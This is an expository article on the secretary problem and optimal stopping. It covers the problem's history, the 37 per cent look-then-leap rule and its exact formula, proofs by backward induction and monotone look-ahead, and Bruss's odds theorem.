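# The Secretary Problem and Optimal Stopping: How to End a Search Without a Threshold Set in Advance

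## What is the secretary problem and where did it come from?

The secretary problem is a question in probability theory about when to end a search. An employer has one post to fill and a known number of applicants, who are interviewed one at a time in random order. After each interview, the employer must either hire that applicant or turn them away for good. The employer can rank the applicants interviewed so far but knows nothing about those still waiting, and wants to hire the best of the whole group. When should the employer stop interviewing and hire?

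The problem is the same whether the options are applicants, suitors, flats or numbered slips of paper. The standard answer is a look-then-leap rule, in which the searcher rejects a fixed number of options at the start, then takes the first one that is better than all of them. With many options, it is best to reject about the first 37 per cent, which gives the searcher about a 37 per cent chance of choosing the best one.

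### The six assumptions

The answer holds only under strict conditions. The statistician Thomas Ferguson (1989), in *Who Solved the Secretary Problem?*, set out six for the basic version:

1. There is one position, so the searcher takes one option.
2. The searcher knows the number of options, n, beforehand.
3. The options come one after another in random order, and every order is equally likely.
4. The searcher could rank all the options from best to worst without ties, and decides only from the relative ranks of those seen so far.
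5. The searcher cannot go back to a rejected option.
6. Only the single best option counts as a success. The second best is worth nothing, exactly like the worst.

Readers tend to overlook the fourth condition. An option's relative rank is its place among those seen so far, and its final rank among all n may be very different. The best of the first three applicants has relative rank 1 but may finish fortieth out of a hundred. The employer in the basic problem sees no test scores and doesn't know what a good applicant looks like in general. Each interview shows only how the applicant compares with those already interviewed.

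An option that is better than every option before it is called a record. Because the search succeeds only if it ends with the best option, there is never a reason to take anything except a record. The best option overall is the last record, but the searcher can't tell from a record whether a better option is still to come.

As Ferguson noted, each of the six conditions has been altered by at least one author, and much of the literature is about the effects of those changes.

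### Stopping rules, and the case of three options

A stopping rule specifies, for every situation a searcher might reach, whether to take the current option or go on, based only on what has come so far. "Take the fifth applicant" is a stopping rule, though a poor one. "Take the last applicant who is better than all earlier ones" is not, because the searcher can't know whether a better one will come later.

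In *Knowing When to Stop* (*American Scientist*, 2009), the mathematician Theodore Hill describes the general problem of watching a process that involves chance and choosing when to act, using only what is known at the time. His examples include a governor deciding when to order an evacuation ahead of a hurricane and a driver looking for a parking space. Optimal stopping theory is the part of probability theory that finds the stopping rule with the best expected result. In the secretary problem, the reward is 1 for choosing the best option and 0 for any other, so the expected result is the probability of choosing the best one, called the success probability.

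Three options, A (the best), B and C (the worst), are enough to show that looking first can help. They can arrive in six equally likely orders, and the table shows which option the searcher takes under three rules. "None" means that no option after the looking phase beats those in it. Some versions of the problem then force the searcher to accept the last option, but that option is never A, so the search fails either way.

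| Order of arrival | Take the first | Reject one, then leap | Reject two, then leap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | none | none |
| A, C, B | A | none | none |
| B, A, C | B | A | none |
| B, C, A | B | A | A |
| C, A, B | C | A | none |
| C, B, A | C | B | A |
| Successes | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

With three options, taking the first or holding out for the last is a blind guess, which finds the best option one time in three. Rejecting the first and then taking the next one that beats it wins half the time. The whole gain comes from comparing the second option with the first. The second beats the first in three of the six possible orders, and in two of those three it is A, the best option, so the searcher should take it. If the second option is worse than the first, it cannot be A, and the searcher loses nothing by going on.

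The middle column also shows both ways a look-then-leap search can fail. In the first two rows, A arrives during the looking phase and the searcher rejects it. In the last row, the searcher sees only C during the looking phase, which sets such a low standard that the searcher accepts B just before A arrives. A longer looking phase makes the first failure more likely and the second less likely.

### Three ways to set a standard

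Most people would say that to end a search, one should decide beforehand what is good enough. The economist Herbert Simon gave this idea its classic form in his 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*. In his example, a man selling a house regards $15,000 as an acceptable price, which serves as a preset threshold. Offers come one at a time, he must accept or refuse each before he hears the next, and he takes the first one that meets his price. Simon was describing how people choose when they lack the knowledge and computing power that economic theory then assumed they had, and he soon named the strategy satisficing.

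Simon considered where the $15,000 comes from in an appendix. If the seller knows how likely each offer is on each future day, he can calculate what he should expect to get by waiting and refuse anything lower. Economists call this threshold a reservation value. It is a better standard than a round number, but the seller needs nearly complete information about future offers to calculate it.

Neither standard works under the six assumptions. Someone who sees only relative ranks has no scale on which to mark "$15,000 or better" and no distribution of values from which to compute a standard. The searcher can only compare options with each other. So the searcher gives up the options in the looking phase, uses the best of them as the standard, and takes the first later option that beats it. Simon came close to this with a second, less informed seller, who starts with a high price, watches what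 people offer and adjusts up or down "without ever making probability calculations". But this seller still begins with a price of his own.

The look-then-leap rule therefore needs no threshold of quality, but it does need a cutoff, the number of options to reject in the looking phase, fixed in advance. A seller with a preset threshold knows the least he will accept but not how long the search will take. With a cutoff, the searcher knows how many options to let pass, but a weak looking phase sets a weak baseline, so nothing guarantees the quality of the option chosen. A sensible cutoff also depends on n, which is why the second assumption matters so much.

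### Kepler's candidates and Cayley's lottery

The earliest practical case Ferguson could find is the astronomer Johannes Kepler's search for a second wife. His first wife died in 1611, and he spent nearly two years considering eleven candidates. He described the search at length in a letter of October 1613. He was strongly attracted to the fifth candidate, an orphan with no dowry, but friends who worried about her lack of rank persuaded him to propose to the fourth instead. After the delay, the fourth turned him down. He then married the fifth, happily by all accounts.

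With eleven options the best cutoff happens to be four, so the fifth is the first that a searcher following the rule could take. Ferguson offered this partly as a joke, but some popular accounts take it seriously and wrongly credit Kepler with discovering the rule. Kepler tried to go back to a candidate he had passed over, and he had been married before, so he had some idea of what he wanted. He also carried on after the refusal, which suggests he was not holding out for the very best or nothing.

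The mathematics begins, more or less, with a lottery that the English mathematician Arthur Cayley proposed in 1875. A player draws one of n tickets of known value and may keep it or draw again from the rest, up to k draws in all, receiving the value of the last ticket drawn. Cayley asked how much the player should expect to win, and worked an example with four tickets worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 pounds. A single draw is worth £2.50 on average. With two draws allowed, a player who draws the 2 can expect £2.67 from the remaining tickets and should draw again, while a player who draws the 3 can expect only £2.33 and should keep it. This strategy makes the lottery worth about £3.17. Three draws raise that to about £3.54, and with four the player can wait for the 4.

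Later solvers used Cayley's method of reasoning back from the last draw to the first. But the player in his lottery knows what the tickets are worth and receives the value of the one he ends with, instead of winning all or nothing as in the secretary problem. Ferguson proposed defining a secretary problem as one whose payoff depends only on the relative ranks of the observations, not on their actual values. Cayley's lottery falls outside that definition and is instead an ancestor of the literature on selling houses and searching for jobs.

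### From word of mouth to print

Nobody has established who first posed the problem in its modern form. It spread by word of mouth for at least ten years before anyone published it. The mathematician Merrill Flood recalled presenting a version, which he called the fiancé problem, at a conference in January 1950. Herbert Robbins remembered discussing it at Columbia University in 1953–54. Frederick Mosteller heard it in 1955 from Andrew Gleason, who said he had heard it from someone else. In 1958 Flood sent colleagues a letter outlining a proof of the best strategy.

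The secretary problem reached print in Martin Gardner's *Mathematical Games* column in the February 1960 issue of Scientific American, as the third in a collection of brain-teasers. Gardner credited it to John H. Fox Jr. of the Minneapolis-Honeywell Regulator Company and L. Gerald Marnie of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who had devised it in 1958 as a betting game called Googol. One player takes as many slips of paper as he likes and writes a different positive number on each, anything from a small fraction to a googol (1 followed by a hundred zeros) or more. The slips are then shuffled face down on a table. The other player turns them up one by one and tries to stop at the largest. He cannot go back to an earlier slip, and if he reaches the last one, he must keep it.

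The game makes a good swindle because most people badly underestimate the chance of winning. According to American Scientist, John Elton, later a mathematician at Georgia Tech, played it with a hundred slips against fellow airmen during the Vietnam War. He asked for ten dollars when he won and paid one when he lost, and he won more than a third of the games.

Gardner's column does not mention a secretary. Kabaeva, Logachov and Yambartsev (2025), in *Bounds for the Success Probability in the Odds Theorem*, traced the other common name, the marriage problem, to a later page of the column, where a woman expects ten men to propose to her before the end of the year and wants the best of them. That story is probably the source of the name, though the term now usually refers to the stable matching of two groups. In Russian, the secretary problem is called the problem of the choosy bride. Gusein-Zade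 (2024), in *The Fastidious Bride*, tells it with a princess and a thousand princes, each too proud to come back once she has refused him. He also credits Gardner with inventing the problem, which cannot be right given what the column says about Fox and Marnie, and the contributions of Flood and others.

### Who solved it?

In March 1960, Scientific American printed an outline of a solution by Leo Moser and J. R. Pounder. Moser had revived Cayley's forgotten lottery four years earlier. In 1961 the British statistician Dennis Lindley was, as far as Ferguson could tell, the first to solve the problem in a scientific journal. Lindley also asked what to do when the second or third best is worth something too. Two years later the Soviet mathematician Evgeny Dynkin derived the same rule from the general theory of stopping random processes. According to Gusein-Zade, Dynkin's method did not work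 even for simple variants such as getting one of the three best, and in 1966, at Dynkin's suggestion, Gusein-Zade found one that did. Also in 1966, John Gilbert and Mosteller published the paper on which much of the later work builds. They allowed the searcher several choices, counted the second best as a success, and considered the case where the searcher sees actual values drawn from a known distribution.

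Ferguson's own answer to the question in his title was "Nobody". He argued that if the secretary problem is the problem as it first appeared in print, then it is Googol, which breaks the fourth assumption because the player sees the numbers themselves as well as their relative ranks. Googol also has an opponent, who picks the numbers and presumably wants to make the player's task as hard as possible. An opponent who wrote 1, 2, 3 and so on up to n would lose every time to a player who knew this and waited for n. This raises the question of whether an opponent can choose numbers that tell the player nothing useful beyond their relative ranks.

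Samuels (1993), in *Secretary Problems as a Source of Benchmark Bounds*, called the 1960 column the "big bang" of the subject and observed that the solution published that March took for granted that only relative ranks mattered. The statisticians of the 1960s avoided the question of whether seeing the actual numbers helps by stating outright that the searcher sees only the ranks. Ferguson then answered most of it in the last two pages of his article, by showing that the opponent can choose the numbers so that seeing them improves the player's chances by as little as the opponent likes.

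Ferguson's answer, "Nobody", depends on treating Googol as the original problem. That is a fair reading of the printed record but a slightly perverse reading of the history, because the versions mathematicians passed around in the 1950s were about choosing a fiancé and had no opponent. For the problem with the six assumptions, Moser and Pounder published the first solution and Lindley published the first in a journal, but Flood's 1958 letter predates both.

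## Why reject the first 37 per cent and then take the next best?

### Skipping half

A cruder version of the rule already does well. Suppose a searcher rejects the first 50 of 100 options and then takes the next one that is better than all of those. Hill pointed out in American Scientist that this searcher is certain to get the best option if it comes in the second half and the second best comes in the first. Only the best option can then beat those already rejected. The best option comes in the second half 50 per cent of the time, and in about half of those cases the second best comes in the first half, so the searcher gets the best option at least a quarter of the time.

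The true figure is higher, because the searcher can also win when the second-best option falls in the second half. About one time in eight, the top two options both fall in the second half and the third best falls in the first. Only the top two can then beat the baseline, and the searcher wins if the better of them comes before the other, so this case adds another 1/16. If the top three all fall in the second half and the fourth best in the first, the searcher wins one time in three, which adds 1/48. Each later case adds less, and the total comes to about 0.347.

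With many options, these fractions hardly depend on how many there are. Picking blindly from a million options gives one chance in a million of getting the best, but skipping the first half million and then taking the next option better than all of those gives a chance of about 0.347. The result depends almost entirely on where the top few options fall relative to the halfway mark, and in what order, so the chance of success does not fall to zero as the number of options grows.

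### The exact formula

A looking phase that covers half the options is too long. To find the best length, we need the probability of success for any cutoff r out of n options. Sánchez Galán (2026), in *Secretary Problem Thresholds and Convergents of 1/e*, derives it by considering each possible position of the best option.

The best option is equally likely to be in any of the n places, so it is in place i with probability 1/n. If i is r or less, the searcher rejects it during the looking phase and loses. If i is greater than r, the searcher takes it exactly when no option between the looking phase and place i beat the baseline, which means the best of the first i − 1 options is one of the first r. Since the order is random, the best of those i − 1 options is equally likely to be in any of their places, so this has probability r/(i − 1).

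Multiplying the two probabilities and adding up over every place after the cutoff gives

**success probability = (r/n) × [1/r + 1/(r + 1) + … + 1/(n − 1)]**

The formula works for any r from 1 to n − 1. A searcher who skips nothing takes the first option and wins with probability 1/n.

With ten options and a cutoff of three, the calculation goes like this:

| Place of the best option | Chance that the searcher takes it |
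|---|---|
| 1, 2 or 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 3/3 = 1 |
| 5 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 6 | 3/5 = 0.6 |
| 7 | 3/6 = 0.5 |
| 8 | 3/7 ≈ 0.429 |
| 9 | 3/8 = 0.375 |
| 10 | 3/9 ≈ 0.333 |

If the best option is in place 4, the searcher is sure to get it, because they could not have stopped earlier. The later the best option comes, the more likely it is that the searcher has already chosen another. The chances of success for places 4 to 10 add up to 3.987, and since the best option has probability 1/10 of being in each place, the overall success probability is 0.3987.

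To see whether three is the best cutoff, compare it with its neighbours. Raising the cutoff from r − 1 to r changes the success probability by

(1/n) × [1/r + 1/(r + 1) + … + 1/(n − 1) − 1]

A longer looking phase therefore increases the chance of winning as long as the sum of fractions is greater than 1. The best cutoff is the largest r for which the sum is at least 1, a test that Kabaeva and colleagues credit to Lindley's 1961 paper. With ten options, the sum starting from 1/3 is 1.329 and the sum starting from 1/4 is 0.996, so the searcher should skip three. Skipping four is nearly as good, with a 0.3983 probability of winning.

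The same test gives the best cutoff for any number of options:

| Number of options | Best cutoff | Success probability | Chance with a blind pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.333 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.458 | 0.250 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.433 | 0.200 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.399 | 0.100 |
| 100 | 37 | 0.371 | 0.010 |

Cutoffs published elsewhere are often higher by one because many authors, including Ferguson, give the first place at which the searcher may stop instead of the number of options to skip. *Why Monday never wins* (2020), a paper about a television cooking show, correctly lists thresholds of 2 for four contestants and 3 for five, with success rates of 45.8 and 43.3 per cent, but then treats the thresholds as the number of contestants to reject. Someone who rejected three contestants out of five would win only 35 per cent of the time.

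### Where the 37 per cent comes from

For large n there is a shortcut. The sum 1/r + 1/(r + 1) + … + 1/(n − 1) is close to the area under the curve 1/t between r and n, which is the natural logarithm of n/r. If x stands for the share of options skipped, r/n, the success probability becomes approximately

x × ln(1/x), or −x ln x

Skipping more options raises x but lowers ln(1/x). Their product, −x ln x, is largest when its derivative, −ln x − 1, is zero. This happens when ln x = −1, so the best share to skip is 1/e, or about 0.368, where e ≈ 2.718 is the base of natural logarithms. At that point ln(1/x) is 1, so the success probability is also 1/e, or about 37 per cent. For skipping half, the formula gives 0.5 × ln 2 ≈ 0.347, which agrees with the earlier calculation.

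*The Duration of Optimal Stopping Problems* (Demers, 2018) gives a more intuitive explanation, based on counting records, which are options better than all those before them. The searcher wins only if exactly one record comes after the cutoff. If there are none, the best option was in the looking phase. If there are two or more, the searcher takes the first and misses a better one. The option in place k is a record with probability 1/k, so if the searcher rejects the first r of n options, the expected number of records after the cutoff is roughly ln(n/r). It makes sense to choose the cutoff that brings this number to one, which is r = n/e, or about 37 per cent of the options.

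The total number of records grows slowly with n. A searcher who looked at every option would expect to see about 5.2 records among 100 options and about 14.4 among a million. But the expected number after a 37 per cent cutoff is about one in both cases, because the extra records come before the cutoff, when the searcher is rejecting every option.

The success probability approaches 1/e from above as the number of options, n, grows. *Second-Order Threshold and Value Asymptotics in Multiple-Stopping Secretary Problems* (Grau Ribas and Sánchez Galán, 2026) proves that it equals 1/e + 0.316/n, plus a remainder that shrinks like 1/n². With 100 options, the first two terms give 0.3710, which is correct to four decimal places. With ten, they give 0.3995, slightly above the true 0.3987. A lower bound by Kabaeva and colleagues is useful for short searches because it depends on the cutoff as well as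 n. For ten options, it guarantees at least 0.3966.

### How the search ends

The rule succeeds about 37 per cent of the time, so it usually fails, in one of the two ways that the three-option example showed. The best option is among the first r with probability r/n, and then no later option can beat the baseline, so the searcher goes through all the rest without finding anything to take. With many options and the best cutoff, this happens in 36.8 per cent of searches. In another 26.4 per cent, the searcher stops too early, on an inferior record. The searcher gets the best option in the remaining 36.8 per cent.

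The chances of each kind of failure are different in short searches. With ten options and a cutoff of three, the searcher has a 30 per cent chance of skipping the best option and a 30.1 per cent chance of stopping before reaching it.

A searcher who stops too early often still gets a good option. *What Do Our Choices Say About Our Preferences?* (Grining, Klonowski and Sulkowska, 2020) gives a formula for the chance that the rule ends with the second-best option, the third best and so on. In a long search, the searcher gets the second best about 13.5 per cent of the time, which is roughly half of all early stops. The searcher gets the third best 6.2 per cent of the time and the fourth best 3.1 per cent. Including the searches that find the best option, the searcher ends up with one of the top two about half the time.

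Skipping the best option is a worse failure, because the searcher then ends with nothing or, in versions that force a choice, with the last option. That option is as likely to be the worst as the second best. With 100 options, its average rank is 51, so the rule does badly for anyone who cares about average quality.

The search also tends to run well past the first 37 per cent of the options. With a cutoff of r, the chance of stopping at a later place k is r/(k(k − 1)), and Demers used this to work out how many options the searcher can expect to see. The median is twice the cutoff, and as the number of options grows, the mean tends to the same value, 2/e, or about 73.6 per cent of the options. With 100 options and a cutoff of 37, about a quarter of searches end by the 49th option and half by the 74th. Another 13 per cent end after that with a choice, and the remaining 37 per cent reach the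 last option without finding one better than the first 37.

Demers also noticed that the cutoff of 1/e, which gives the best chance of success, leads to the most interviewing after the cutoff. A searcher who rejects the first share x of the candidates interviews a further share of x × ln(1/x) on average, which is the same expression as the success probability. Someone who pays for each interview would want an earlier cutoff.

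### What a wrong cutoff costs

Few searchers will hit the best cutoff exactly, but they lose little by missing it. In a long search, the success probability depends on the share skipped as follows:

| Share skipped | Success probability |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.150 |
| 10% | 0.230 |
| 20% | 0.322 |
| 25% | 0.347 |
| 30% | 0.361 |
| 36.8% | 0.368 |
| 45% | 0.359 |
| 50% | 0.347 |
| 60% | 0.306 |
| 75% | 0.216 |
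| 90% | 0.095 |

Skipping a quarter of a long list gives the same chance of winning as skipping half, because ¼ ln 4 equals ½ ln 2. Either choice wins about two percentage points less often than the best cutoff. With 100 options the chances are slightly higher, at 0.3504 for skipping 25 and 0.3491 for skipping 50, compared with 0.3710 for skipping 37.

The curve is flat near the top because, to a first approximation, a small error in either direction has no effect. The loss grows with the square of the error. Missing the best share by five percentage points lowers the chance of success by about a third of a percentage point, and missing it by ten lowers it by about one and a half.

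Missing the best cutoff by a fixed number of places matters even less as n grows. Grau Ribas and Sánchez Galán proved that if the cutoff stays within any fixed number of places of n/e, the loss in success probability shrinks in proportion to 1/n². With 100 options, skipping 36 or 38 instead of 37 lowers the probability by less than 0.0003, and skipping 32 or 42 lowers it by 0.003 to 0.004. With 1,000 options, an error of five places would lower it by only about 0.00003.

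Large errors in the length of the looking phase lower the chance of choosing the best option, and their most likely cause is a wrong estimate of the number of options. Suppose the searcher expects 100 options and skips 37. If 50 turn up, the searcher has skipped three-quarters of them, and the chance of choosing the best falls to 0.225. If 200 turn up, the searcher has skipped 18.5 per cent, and the chance is still 0.314. With a fixed looking phase, overestimating the number of options by a factor of two is therefore worse than underestimating it by the same factor.

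### Rules of thumb and exact cutoffs

Dividing the number of options, n, by e and rounding to the nearest whole number gives a cutoff that can be slightly off. With ten options, n/e is 3.68, which rounds to four, but the best cutoff is three. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Secretary problem* describes the solution for large n in much the same way, as the cutoff whose share of the options is closest to 1/e, before giving the exact formula.

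Sánchez Galán (2026), in *Asymptotic Rounding Laws for Optimal Thresholds in Secretary Problems*, worked out how to round n/e to get the best cutoff. For large n, the best cutoff is always n/e rounded either down or up, and it is almost always the whole-number part of n/e + 0.316, where 0.316 is half of 1 − 1/e. This means rounding up only if the fractional part of n/e is above about 0.684. The exceptions occur when n/e + 0.316 is extremely close to a whole number, and they become rarer as n grows. Ordinary rounding goes up from 0.5, so its cutoff is one too high for about 18 per cent of values of n.

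The proof is for large n, but the recipe also gives the right answer for every row of the table of best cutoffs. For ten options, 3.679 + 0.316 = 3.995, which is just under four, so the recipe gives a cutoff of three. Ordinary rounding of 3.679 gives four, but this mistake lowers the probability of success by only 0.0004, so the more exact recipe is of interest mainly to mathematicians.

For some numbers of options, the exact cutoff can be read from a fraction that approximates 1/e. Writing 1/e as a continued fraction, a chain of fractions nested inside one another, and cutting the chain off at each step gives increasingly accurate approximations: 1/3, 3/8, 4/11, 7/19, 32/87, 39/106 and so on. The writer Julian Havil had observed that the numerator of each seemed to be the best cutoff when the denominator was the number of options. In a June 2026 paper on convergents, Sánchez Galán proved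 this for every such fraction with a denominator of at least three. So a searcher with 8 options should skip the first 3, one with 19 should skip 7 and one with 106 should skip 39. For the eleven candidates Kepler considered, the cutoff is 4.

The later paper on rounding contains an odder result of the same kind. If the number of options is a factorial, k!, then for large enough k the best cutoff is the number of ways to rearrange k objects so that none stays in its original place. This already holds for 4! = 24 options, where the best cutoff is 9, and for 5! = 120, where it is 44.

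Other researchers have looked for rules that adjust during the search. Seong (2025), in *Heuristic Solutions for the Best Secretary Problem*, simulated eight rules on searches of 50 to 1,000 options, with 10,000 runs for each combination. One sets the cutoff so that the expected number of later records is one. Another counts the records so far and shortens the looking phase if there have been more than expected. A third occasionally accepts a record before the cutoff, and a fourth takes a majority vote of the other rules. When the values were independent, every rule won about 35 to 38 per cent of the time.

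Seong concluded that the new rules match or exceed the classical ones, but the simulations cannot show that the new rules are better. If the options come in random order and the searcher sees only ranks, no rule can beat the best cutoff, as the next section shows. Most of the differences are also about the size of the simulation noise. With 10,000 runs, the standard error of each success rate is about half a percentage point. Two of the eight rules, the exact rule and the odds rule, lead to the same cutoff in this problem, but their simulated success rates differed by as much as 1.2 percentage points. The two widest gaps between rules were about 2.1 points, and in both cases the lower success rate belonged to a new rule that phases in acceptance gradually around the cutoff.

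The simulations illustrate how little an error of one place matters. With 100 options, Seong's exact rule stopped after about 75 on average. The formula gives an average of 74.1 for a cutoff of 37 and 75.1 for a cutoff of 38. With 50 options, the averages also fit a cutoff one higher than the best. The program therefore appears to have skipped one option too many, probably through the same confusion over thresholds as in the cooking-show paper, and the success rates were too noisy to reveal it.

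The rule that counts records saved time, stopping after about 70 of 100 options on average with no clear loss of success. But when options come in random order, the number of records so far doesn't help predict how many are still to come, so the rule was reacting to chance. A searcher can save the same amount of time by skipping fewer options. By the exact formula, always skipping the first 33 also means seeing about 70 options on average, and it wins 36.9 per cent of the time.

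Seong also tested the rules on values that each depended partly on the one before, so that good options tended to come close together. Success rates fell to between 30 and 35 per cent for all the rules, and fell most in short searches. The exact rule won about 30 per cent of the time with 50 options and 34 per cent with 1,000. This is likely because records come in clusters, so a better option often comes soon after the first record past the cutoff. None of the adaptive rules did clearly better than the fixed cutoff here either.

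## How do we know that no other rule does better?

The success formula applies only to look-then-leap rules. It shows that skipping the first three of ten options beats skipping two or four, but a searcher could use other kinds of rule. They could take a record at the fourth option only if few records came before it, accept records in some parts of the search but not others, or decide by tossing a coin. To prove that no such rule does better, we need a method that covers every stopping rule at once.

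### Working back from the last option

Suppose a searcher with ten options has just seen a record, an option better than all those before it. If they take it, they win only if it is the best of all ten. The option in place k is the best so far with probability 1/k and the best of all with probability 1/10, so a record in place k is the best of all with probability k/10. With n options, stopping on a record in place k wins with probability k/n.

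The value of continuing is the chance of winning after rejecting the current option and then making the best possible decisions. It is harder to calculate than the value of stopping because it depends on those later decisions. Backward induction handles this by starting at the end, where no decisions remain, as Cayley did with his lottery.

A searcher who has rejected all ten options has no chance of getting the best one. One who has rejected nine should therefore take the tenth if it is a record, which has probability 1/10, so the chance of success after nine rejections is 0.1. After eight rejections, the ninth option is a record with probability 1/9. If it is, the searcher should take it, because taking it succeeds with probability 0.9 and rejecting it with probability only 0.1. If it is not, the searcher moves on with a chance of 0.1. The chance of success after eight rejections is therefore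 1/9 × 0.9 + 8/9 × 0.1, or about 0.189.

The same step works at every place. The worth of going on from place k is

1/(k + 1) × [the larger of (k + 1)/n and the worth of going on from place k + 1] + k/(k + 1) × [the worth of going on from place k + 1]

Freeman (1983), in *The Secretary Problem and Its Extensions*, credits Lindley with solving the problem this way. For ten options, the results are:

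| Place of the record | Worth of stopping | Worth of going on |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.100 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 0.189 |
| 7 | 0.7 | 0.265 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.327 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.373 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.398 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.399 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.399 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.399 |

The searcher should reject any record in the first three places and accept the first record that appears from the fourth place on, which is the look-then-leap rule with a cutoff of three.

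The two columns can cross only once, because the value of stopping rises with each place and the value of continuing never does. Someone who has rejected three options can always reject the fourth as well, so continuing from place three is worth at least as much as continuing from place four.

The calculation covers every possible rule. At each place the searcher has only two actions, and the table shows which is better if the searcher plays as well as possible afterwards. A rule that departs from the table at some place can do no better there. Tossing a coin to choose doesn't help, because it only averages the expected results of the two actions.

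### Why the earlier ranks do not matter

The table gives a single value for continuing at each position, regardless of what happened before. This needs justification, because a searcher who has seen four records in the first five options might expect more to follow, or think that few are left.

An option's relative rank is its rank among the options seen so far, and these ranks are independent of each other. With three options, the first always has relative rank 1, the second has rank 1 or 2, and the third has rank 1, 2 or 3. That makes six possible sequences of relative ranks, and each of the six orders of arrival produces a different one. For example, if A is the best option and C the worst, the order B, A, C gives the ranks 1, 1, 3. Since the orders are equally likely, so are the sequences. The same count works for any n, because there are 1 × 2 × … × n sequences and just as many orders.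 The option in place k is therefore equally likely to have any relative rank from 1 to k, regardless of the ranks before it.

Without independence, the searcher might need a separate value of continuing for every possible history. After nine options there are 362,880 possible rankings, and with independence a single value covers them all. Many other stopping problems lack this property, including some in which the searcher learns about an unknown distribution along the way, and simple induction becomes unmanageable.

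### Looking ahead to the next record

Backward induction shows which rule is best for ten options, but a search with a thousand needs a table with a thousand rows. The one-step look-ahead rule is a shortcut. The searcher stops if the reward for stopping now is at least as high as the expected reward for going on exactly one more step and stopping there.

Ferguson's textbook chapter *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* shows that a searcher who follows this rule can stop too early. If one more step offers more than stopping now, the searcher is right to continue, because at least one way of continuing is better than stopping. But if one more step offers less, stopping can still be a mistake. For example, if the rewards are certain to be 1, then 0, then 2, a searcher who looks only one step ahead stops at 1 and misses the 2.

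This mistake cannot happen in a finite search of the kind that Chow and Robbins called monotone in 1961. In a monotone problem, once looking one step ahead favours stopping, it favours stopping at every later step too, whatever happens in between. The proof works backwards. With one step left, looking one step ahead covers the rest of the search. With two steps left, the searcher knows that going on would mean stopping at the next step, so the choice is between stopping now and stopping one step later, which is the comparison the rule makes. The same argument applies at each earlier step, back to the point where the rule first favoured stopping.

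One of Ferguson's examples is a burglar who loses all his loot if the police catch him. If each burglary succeeds with probability 0.9, he should retire once the loot reaches nine times the average haul. At that point, the one-in-ten risk of losing everything cancels out the expected gain from another burglary. The loot never shrinks while he is free, so from then on another burglary would never raise his expected total.

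The secretary problem is not monotone if the searcher looks ahead one option at a time. The next option after place k is a record with probability 1/(k + 1) and would then be worth (k + 1)/n, so going on for one more option is worth 1/n. Stopping on a record at place k is worth k/n, which is always at least 1/n. A searcher who compared only these two choices would therefore take the first option, which is no better than picking at random.

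Dynkin (1963), in *Optimal choice of the stopping moment of a Markov process*, a paper of three pages, supplied the general theory, and his treatment of the secretary problem gets round the difficulty by ignoring everything except the records. The places where records occur form a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the present one. If the current record is in place k, the next one is in place l with probability

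k/(l(l − 1))

If the current record is in place k, the next record is in place l with probability k/(l(l − 1)). The options between them must all fail to be records, which has probability k/(l − 1), and the option in place l must be one, which has probability 1/l. If the current record is the third of ten options, the next is the fourth with probability 0.25, the fifth with probability 0.15, and so on. With probability 0.3 there is no later record.

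Now the searcher can look ahead to the next record instead of the next option. A record in place l is worth l/n. Multiplying this by the probability of each place and adding up gives the worth of passing up the current record and taking the next one:

(k/n) × [1/k + 1/(k + 1) + … + 1/(n − 1)]

Stopping now is worth k/n, so going on is better exactly when the sum in brackets is greater than 1. The sum gets smaller as k grows, and k is larger at each new record, so once the sum has fallen to 1 or less, it stays there. The problem is therefore monotone, and the look-ahead rule is optimal. We used the same sum earlier only to choose the best cutoff, and we now know that no stopping rule of any kind does better than that cutoff.

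Assuming that the searcher will take the next record can understate the chance of success from continuing. With ten options, this assumption gives 0.283 after the first option and 0.366 after the second. The true chance is 0.399 in both cases, because taking the next record is not the best plan so early in the search. Both estimates still exceed the chances of success from stopping, 0.1 and 0.2, so the searcher makes the right decision.

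### Adding up the odds

The same reasoning applies to many problems that don't involve ranking. *Sum the Odds to One and Stop* (Bruss, 2000) covers any series of independent events in which the aim is to stop on the last one that happens. An investor might want to sell on the last price rise of the year, and a doctor might want to end a series of experimental treatments with the last patient they help.

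Let p_j be the probability that the event happens at step j, and let q_j = 1 − p_j be the probability that it does not. The odds of the event are r_j = p_j/q_j, so an event with a probability of 1/4 has odds of 1/3. The odds theorem gives the best rule:

1. Starting from the last step, add up the odds backwards until the total reaches or exceeds 1. Call the step where this happens s. If the total never reaches 1, let s be the first step.
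2. Let everything before step s go by, then stop on the first event that happens from step s on.

The success probability is

**(q_s × … × q_n) × (r_s + … + r_n)**

The proof in Ferguson's chapter uses the look-ahead rule. Suppose an event has just happened. Stopping wins if no other event follows, which has probability equal to the product of all the later q's. Going on to the next event and stopping there wins if exactly one more event follows. The probability that this single event happens at step i is the same product with p_i in place of q_i, or the product times r_i. Adding up over all later steps, the probability of winning by going on is the probability of winning by stopping now times the sum of the later odds. The searcher should therefore stop when the later odds add up to no more than 1. That sum can only fall as the search continues, so the problem is monotone.

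In the secretary problem, the event at step j is that option j is a record. Its probability is 1/j and its odds are 1/(j − 1). With ten options, the sum runs as follows:

| Option | Probability of a record | Odds | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1/10 | 1/9 | 0.111 |
| 9 | 1/9 | 1/8 | 0.236 |
| 8 | 1/8 | 1/7 | 0.379 |
| 7 | 1/7 | 1/6 | 0.546 |
| 6 | 1/6 | 1/5 | 0.746 |
| 5 | 1/5 | 1/4 | 0.996 |
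| 4 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1.329 |

The total passes 1 at option four, so the searcher should skip three options. The q's from option four to option ten multiply to 3/10, and 0.3 × 1.329 gives the familiar success probability of 0.3987. Bruss remarked that, as far as he knew, nobody had noticed this method until he published it in 1984, although the independence of relative ranks appears throughout the earlier work. At the time, he had not seen that the method applied more widely.

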